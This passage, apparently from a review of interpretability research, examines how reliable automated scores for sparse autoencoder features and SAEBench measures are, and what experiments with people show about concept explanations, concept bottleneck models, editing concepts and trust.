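### Hidden meanings and near-duplicates

A label may also describe only one of a feature's meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, which are rare in ordinary text. If a random test set mentions neither, the label "Socrates" can get a perfect score, because the scorer only has to predict that the feature is inactive everywhere.

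The DAME test sorts texts into three groups by how strongly a feature responds to them. The scorer gets the feature's label and one text from each group, and must order the three texts by the strength of the response. Only the exact order counts as correct, so a random guess is right one time in six.

Zhang and Wang tested automated scores on 80 artificial features. For each one, they compared the correct description with a version that swapped the texts causing high and medium activation. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Yes/no tests of whether a text activates the feature did so for at most 22, because the swap does not change which texts activate it.

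They then applied DAME to more than 600 autoencoders to find out whether the features that account for most of the activation are also the easiest to interpret. A feature's dominance is its share of the total activation. If a code contains 1.4 for "unfriendly staff", 1.1 for "hot food" and zeros elsewhere, the dominance of "unfriendly staff" is 1.4 ÷ 2.5 = 0.56.

The scorer found the exact order in 61.8 percent of the tests for the most dominant quarter of features, and in 64.1 percent for the rest. Zhang and Wang conclude that dominant features are "systematically less interpretable", which is a strong description of a 2.3-point gap. The gap was almost 6 points for one of the seven autoencoder designs, but two designs showed no significant difference. A feature that accounts for a large share of the activation also doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the model's output.

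Scoring features one at a time cannot reveal near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang looked for them by comparing the features' decoder directions and counting pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. In the median autoencoder, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many such pairs per feature as the average for all active features.

In an autoencoder for Pythia 160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 in common, so a labelling model would probably describe them differently. Yet adding either feature's direction to the model raised its score for the word "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61). Someone who removed one of these features to change the model's output might find that the other still had the same effect.

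### Which benchmark measures hold up

Developers use scores like these to decide which autoencoder design is better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests, in three ways:

- Chanin ran each measure five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, to see how much the score varied by chance.
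- Where possible, Chanin applied the measures to 35 autoencoders trained on artificial data with 16,384 known features, to see whether autoencoders that recovered these features better got higher scores.
- Chanin measured autoencoders repeatedly during training, to see whether the scores improved and could tell different designs apart.

The table gives the results of the first two tests. Variation is the standard deviation divided by the average score. The last column gives the rank correlation between the score and how closely an autoencoder's directions matched the known ones.

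| Measure | What it tests | Variation | Correlation with known quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Can a few features classify texts, on 5 datasets? | 0.3% | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| sae-probes | The same, on 113 datasets | 0.2% | Not tested separately |
| TPP | Does deleting some features damage one classifier but spare related ones? | 39% | −0.03 with 10 deleted features, 0.60 with 500 |
| SCR | Does deleting some features remove a misleading association? | 4.4% | 0.65 with 10 deleted features, −0.64 with 500 |
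| RAVEL | Can features change one fact about something and leave others alone? | 0.2% | Not testable |
| Automated interpretability | Do labels predict when features are active? | 0.5% | Not testable |

Chanin advises against using TPP and SCR. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse. TPP correlated even better with known quality when the task used features that the autoencoders were too small to learn. With the standard 10 features deleted, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder, built directly from the known features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

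Even the most reliable measure, sae-probes, did not easily distinguish versions of the same design. Chanin trained four such versions three times each, and the automated interpretability score did not reliably distinguish them because it varied too much between training runs and between points in the same run.

Automated interpretability scores vary little when researchers repeat them on a finished autoencoder. Their standard deviation was 0.004, so by Chanin's calculation the scores of two autoencoders, each scored once, must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. Consistent scores can still measure something other than interpretability. The artificial data could not show whether these do, because its features have no meaning in ordinary language for a label to describe.

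The automated score depends only on when a feature is active, so it does not measure whether changing that feature would have the effect its label suggests. Chanin shuffled an autoencoder's decoder so that each feature was active on the same texts as before but had another feature's direction. The automated score stayed at 0.790, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An autoencoder with random weights still had an automated score of 0.694.

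### Comparisons with people

The system in *From Input to Output* describes what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output, then explains how the two descriptions are connected. A language model rates this explanation from 1 to 5, and 4 or higher is a pass. Two researchers experienced in interpreting sparse autoencoders also rated the explanations for 40 features, without seeing the model's scores or each other's ratings.

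The model's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two researchers' ratings. Its pass-or-fail decisions matched theirs on 38 and 37 of the 40 features. The correlations are more informative, because raters who pass nearly everything will often agree even if their judgement is poor. In a separate check on a larger set of features, a second language model's pass-or-fail decisions about these explanations matched the first model's 80 percent of the time.

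This is good evidence that a language model can rate such explanations much as specialists do. It does not validate simulation or detection scores, which work differently. Raters can also agree on an incomplete label because they are all missing the same evidence. If a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but the examples mention only Socrates, a person and a language model could both approve the label "Socrates". The study also did not test whether someone without experience could use an explanation to predict what a feature will do.

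Tian and colleagues' annotators confirmed that the generated texts resembled the activating ones, but did not grade the labels. The team also inspected features with high sensitivity and low automated scores and found that most of them seemed interpretable, so the scores can be too low as well as too high. For word dimensions, the closest check is Musil and Mareček's comparison of people with language models on the word intrusion test, but it covered only totals. Heap and colleagues chose fuzzing partly because it correlates with simulation scoring, but simulation scoring is also automated.

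### Controls for an automated score

Shuffling the labels is a simple way to test whether a scorer uses them. When each feature had another feature's label, Jev's correlation on Chen's new passages fell from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models used the labels.

Chen also recommends reporting the score of the best label-free rule on the same test items. On the new passages, always predicting activity at the same position scored at most 0.015. Using the true activations to choose the best position for each feature raised this to 0.171. This is a demanding comparison because no real scorer has access to the true activations, and Llama's score of 0.194 was not clearly better.

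Better test items give such rules less to work with. If a rule uses only the marks in a fuzzing test, its balanced accuracy can be at most

½ × (1 + d)

where d measures how much the marks in active and inactive passages differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Suppose the ninth token has a mark in 90 percent of active passages and 10 percent of inactive ones, and the marks differ in no other way. Then d is 0.8, and a rule can reach 0.9 without the label. If the marks follow the same pattern in both groups, d is 0 and the rule can do no better than chance. Chen derived this solution but has not yet built such a test.

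The explainer and the scorer also need separate examples. Chen found that in delphi, an open-source scoring program, the explainer had already used 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature to write the label. To check for texts that a feature misses, researchers need a further test with new texts, as in the sensitivity study.

None of these controls shows that a feature reflects something the model learned. The "trainers" feature in an untrained network could have an accurate label and pass all of them. Showing that a feature was learned requires comparing the trained model with a random one, preferably one whose weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, such random models resembled the trained model more closely than the same model before training did, so they are a harder test.

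## What experiments with people show

Automated scores do not show whether a readable representation helps anyone. Finding out takes experiments with people, and these measure at least four different outcomes. Suppose an employee works with the complaints model, which sends reviews to the kitchen or the floor manager and displays concepts such as "cold food":

- She recognises what a concept means if she can tell which reviews it applies to.
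- She predicts the model's output if she can say where it will send a review before she sees the answer.
- She notices its errors if she can tell when a review has gone to the wrong place.
- She decides better if more reviews reach the right place than when she works alone or sees only the model's answer.

Success at one of these does not ensure success at the others, though studies often treat it as evidence that it does. For example, an employee who has memorized all of a model's weights can predict its outputs and still accept the wrong ones.

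### Recognising what a part means

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an explanation for a network that had classified a photograph as a bedroom. The explanation is a formula that assigns a number to each of 37 concepts, including +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for a sofa. To use the formula, a person has to check which of the 37 concepts appear in the photograph. The researchers tested 125 crowd workers on lists of different lengths. On average, participants recognised 71.7 percent of the concepts in an image when the list had 8 entries, and 56.8 percent when it had 32.

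Most participants wanted to see no more than 32 concepts, and the paper treats this as an upper limit. The recognition results suggest a lower limit, since people shown 32 concepts already missed more than two in five of those they were supposed to recognize.

Recognising a concept also tells a person little if its name doesn't describe what the network has learned. Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 neurons of one network twice, using two different collections of labelled images, and 60 of them got very different names. One neuron was named "pool table" using one collection and "horse" using the other. They also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. "Toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to learn than "bathroom", which makes it doubtful that the network identifies bathrooms by first identifying these objects.

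More recent experiments have tested features of sparse autoencoders. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) first checks an older test, in which people see images that activate a unit strongly or weakly and then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for one network and 53.6 percent for another. Clues unrelated to what the unit responds to had therefore raised scores on the older test, and more so for the first network. People had originally scored 83 percent for the first network and 80 percent for the second, but the second comes out ahead once the scores from the altered test are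 subtracted.

In their own experiment, participants see nine images that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps of where it is active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. They then do one of two tasks, neither of which involves choosing between two images. In the "where" task, they click on the part of a new image where they expect the feature to be active. In the "what" task, they describe the feature in words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

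A click in the right place is easier when a feature is active across half the image, so the score for the "where" task corrects for this. Let p be the share of the image that is less active than the clicked point, and p_μ the share that is less active than the image's average. For a click on a point of above-average activity,

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) ÷ (1 − p_μ)

If 70 percent of an image has below-average activity and the clicked point is more active than 85 percent of the image, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.75. A click on a point of exactly average activity scores 0.5, which counts as chance.

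The study compared six networks and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two networks, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, were trained on images with category labels. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks trained on images with captions or on images alone. The "where" scores below are out of 100, and agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

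| Network | "Where" score | Agreement on "what" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of about the same size. People did better with networks whose features are active in small, well-defined regions (a correlation of 0.91 for the "where" task). This makes sense because a small region gives a person something definite to point to.

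Colin and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict interpretability, because people's scores did not correlate significantly with any of three measures of performance. But with only six networks, even a strong correlation may not be statistically significant. The correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.60 for image classification and from −0.54 to −0.77 for dividing an image into labelled regions. These results give no reason to expect better networks to have more readable features, and they don't rule out a decline in readability as performance improves.

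### Predicting the output and catching its errors

Predicting a model's output is a stricter test of understanding than recognising its concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to predict what a network would answer. People given explanations made of 8 concepts were right 64.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 60.0 percent for people who saw example images instead. Individual results varied so widely (the standard deviations were 24 and 30 points) that the researchers saw little or no advantage for concepts.

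An older series of experiments shows that people can get better at predicting a model's output while getting worse at detecting its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model. The model used either two or eight input features, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed, and the same predicted prices, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

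The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. For each of twelve apartments, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, although following it would have made them more accurate.

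The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were far too high. People who had seen the weights were less likely to correct these prices. An invented formula shows how this can happen:

price = $300,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $200,000

The formula gives $1.4 million for a 700-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and $800,000 for the same flat with one bathroom. Someone busy checking the arithmetic may not ask whether two extra bathrooms are worth $600,000 to a buyer.

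The researchers tested this interpretation in their last experiment by adding a note that pointed out the unusual apartments. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared, which suggests that people had understood the formula but overlooked what was unusual about the apartments. In another experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its errors better than such participants had in the earlier experiments. The series had 3,800 participants.

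Everything in this study was designed to be readable, including the eight features. The model's input was correct, and the fault was in the formula. In a concept bottleneck model, the concept values can also be wrong, and researchers have since tested whether seeing these values helps people catch errors.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The email task was familiar, but its concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were open to interpretation. When two of the researchers annotated the emails independently, they agreed on only 74 percent of the concept values. The bird task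 was unfamiliar, but its concepts, such as "striped chest", were easier to see, and the same two researchers agreed on 90 percent.

Each model had only six concepts, a choice the researchers base on the results of Ramaswamy and colleagues. Participants classified ten items and never learned whether they were right. The model was right on eight of the ten and wrong on two. Each person had one of four kinds of support:

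| Support | Emails, correct answers | Birds, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| The label and the six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The label and six concepts that the person can edit | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three supported groups did significantly better than people without support, but with birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did. The three supported groups did not differ significantly from each other in either study, so the table is good evidence that support helps but weak evidence that concepts add to it. Even the best groups scored only slightly above the 80 percent that someone would have scored by copying every label.

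In the bird study, the researchers excluded 38 percent of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed these checks, 130 were in the group without support. Those who remained in that group were probably more attentive than average, so the study may understate how much support helps.

People who saw the concepts were right 68 percent of the time on emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). This is the clearest sign in either study that readable concepts help people catch errors. But people who could edit the same concepts did not do significantly better than those who saw only the label. Each participant saw just two emails that the model got wrong, drawn from a set of six.

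The gain on these emails hardly shows in the overall accuracy, because the model was usually right:

overall accuracy = 0.8 × (accuracy where the model is right) + 0.2 × (accuracy where it is wrong)

If a model is wrong in 20 percent of cases, raising the share of those errors that people detect from 55 to 68 percent adds only 2.6 points to overall accuracy. Reporting only overall accuracy could therefore hide a substantial gain in error detection.

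With birds, support helped mainly on photographs that the model got right. People were right on 74 percent of these without support, 85 percent when they saw the label, and about 90 percent when they also saw concepts. On photographs that the model got wrong, no two groups differed significantly. Accuracy there, inferred from the reported averages, was roughly 70 percent without support, 55 percent with the label, 50 percent with fixed concepts, and 60 percent with editable concepts. These figures are imprecise and come from only four photographs, but they don't suggest that people with concepts caught more errors than people working alone.

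### Did the edits help?

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). The others mostly used the option as intended. With birds, participants changed 33 percent of the concept values that were wrong and 5 percent of those that were right. With emails, the figures were 22 and 9 percent.

When participants edited at least one concept, they classified 88 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 79 percent when they edited none. For emails, accuracy was 82 percent with edits and 83 percent without. Participants chose when to edit, so the 9-point difference for birds does not show that edits improve decisions. The same difference would appear if edits had no effect but attentive people were right 88 percent of the time, inattentive people were right 79 percent of the time, and only the attentive people edited. People may also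 edit when they can clearly see in a photograph what the model has missed, in cases where they would have been right anyway.

Bogani and colleagues also excluded participants who had never edited a concept. Accuracy with editable concepts then rose to 86 percent for birds, significantly above the 79 percent for the label alone (p = 0.049). This comparison is biased towards editable concepts, because the label-only group presumably included just as many inattentive people, whom the researchers could not identify and remove.

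The researchers acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains everything, because removing the same kind of participant from the email study brought no comparable improvement. This only partly answers the concern, since attention may matter more when the task is unfamiliar. Their statistical analysis, which accounts for differences between participants and between photographs, provides better evidence. Even among people who edited at least once, editing was associated with more correct answers about birds. But this analysis cannot rule out that people edited when they already knew the answer.

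The ability to edit concepts was randomly assigned, so the fairest comparison is between everyone with fixed concepts and everyone with editable ones. The difference was 1 point for birds and none for emails.

Correcting concepts could help the bird model more than the email model. When the researchers replaced the bird model's own concept values with the annotated ones, its accuracy on the test images rose from 81 to 100 percent. The same change raised the email model's accuracy only from about 92 to 93 percent, so correct edits could have repaired very few of its mistakes.

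Some of the names on the screen also did not match what the bird model had learned. The "crested head" classifier was trained on annotations of a brown crown, and the "warm-coloured eyebrow" classifier on annotations of the nape (the back of the neck). A participant who saw a brown crown without a crest might have switched off "crested head" even though the classifier had correctly detected the brown crown. This failure of concept alignment may have hidden some of the benefit of editing.

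### Blackjack players and dermatologists

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested similar models with 104 lay people who played blackjack and 12 people with expertise in dermatology. The blackjack model recognised concepts such as the total value of the player's cards and recommended a move. One version recommended the best move about 99 percent of the time, and another about 81 percent.

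With the accurate version, players chose the best move 84.6 percent of the time when they saw only the recommendation and 91.0 percent when they also saw the concepts. With the less accurate version, the figures were 78.1 and 81.4 percent. The combined difference was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), which checks only for improvement. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value about twice as large, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The eight groups averaged 13 people each, so this is modest evidence that concepts help. Letting players edit the concepts produced no significant further gain, and only 23 of the 52 players who could edit them did.

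In one study, experts each judged whether ten photographs showed malignant melanoma or a harmless growth. They were right 78.3 percent of the time, and the model was right on 70 percent of the same photographs. All the experts could see and edit concepts, so the study cannot show whether seeing or editing them helped.

The researchers conclude that experts trusted the model too much when they made no edits. On photographs without edits, the experts agreed with the model's original answer 82 percent of the time, well above its 70 percent accuracy. On photographs with edits, they agreed 66 percent of the time. But self-selection is a problem here, as it was with the sparrows. Experts presumably edited more often when the model seemed wrong, so the model may have been right more often on the photographs without edits.

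Simulated corrections usually make a model's labels more accurate. When people in the study changed the concept values, those values mostly became more accurate, but the labels improved only with the less accurate blackjack model. With the experts and with the accurate blackjack model, label accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell.

One explanation is that many edits were not corrections. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as a correction if a player changed a concept's value only once, to near 0 or 1, and only 83 of the 243 edits met this definition. In the others, players set intermediate values or changed the same concept several times, apparently to see how the recommendation would change. Exploring a model this way may help a person understand it, even if each edit makes its answer worse.

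### Explanations that should teach a strategy

People may also be expected to make better decisions after they stop using the system. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people to find a broken part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test divides the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven yields 0.54 bits. Participants were scored on how much information their chosen test would yield, relative to the best one available.

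A program learned the strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models turned these rules into explanations in plain English. Of the 144 people analysed, 40 practised with feedback but no explanations, 62 also read the generated explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. Everyone then worked on new circuit problems and two related kinds of problem: finding a blockage in a system of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem.

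Ai and colleagues then divided the participants into smaller groups in several ways. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those who read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than both other groups. Those who read the generated explanations had no such advantage. The researchers suggest that the generated explanations were too long and detailed for the task, whereas the experts' versions concentrated on the main rule. Because they tried several divisions, this result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

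Language models had also graded the generated explanations higher than simple hand-written templates, even though the templates had helped people learn a game and a sorting method in two of the team's earlier experiments. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the generated explanations. Newer models may write better ones, but a high grade from another language model would not be enough to show that.

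### Why ratings are a poor substitute

In several of these studies, people's ratings of how clear an explanation was, or how much they trusted the system, did not match their performance, though ratings are easier to collect. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating them and agreed least on what they meant.

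Furby and colleagues asked participants to rate the explanations on a standard questionnaire. Participants who had seen the accurate model's recommendations without explanations gave an average rating of 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.78 in the group with the highest average. These participants had no explanations to rate, so they may have rated the recommendations or the experience as a whole.

Trust has a further problem, which is that more of it is not always better. Suppose a model is right on eight of ten emails, and three people use it:

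| Person | Follows the model on | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | all ten emails | 8 |
| Ben | the eight it gets right | 10 |
| Carla | six it gets right and the two it gets wrong | 6 |

Ana trusts the model most but does worse than Ben. Ben and Carla follow it equally often and might report the same level of trust, but Ben makes no mistakes and Carla makes four. A useful measure has to record how often people follow the model when it is right separately from how often they follow it when it is wrong.

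In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups with support. On one item, whether the system could do the task better than a human novice, people who had edited concepts rated it lower than people who saw only the label. With birds, the people who had edited concepts were also more accurate than those who saw only the label. They had seen some of the model's wrong concept values, so their lower rating may have been justified.

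### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares people given a readable representation with people given an explained contextual embedding for the same task. In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, the group that saw only labels used the same concept bottleneck model with the concepts hidden, and got no explanation. A better result for the groups with concepts would therefore show that seeing concepts is better than seeing labels alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues come closer to the missing comparison, because they explained a network's outputs with concepts to some people and with examples to others. But they fitted the concepts to a finished network, which did not use them to make its predictions.

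Sorting emails would be a suitable task for the missing experiment. One group would see a model's answers to a few yes/no questions about each email. The other would see the label from a classifier that uses a contextual embedding, along with highlighted words or the most similar emails from the training data. Both groups could make corrections. The researchers would use only emails that both models label the same way, so that any difference between the groups comes from what people see and not from different model mistakes.

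A second version would let each model make its own mistakes, since a readable model may be less accurate but easier to correct. The email study allows a rough estimate of how much less accurate it could be. The study's figures imply that people who saw concepts were right on about 87 percent of the emails that the model got right and 68 percent of the others. If those rates stayed the same, these people would be right 81 percent of the time with a model that was right only 69 percent of the time. The group that saw only labels needed a model that was right 80 percent of the time to reach the same result. The rates would probably change, because people who see more mistakes may also start to reject correct answers.
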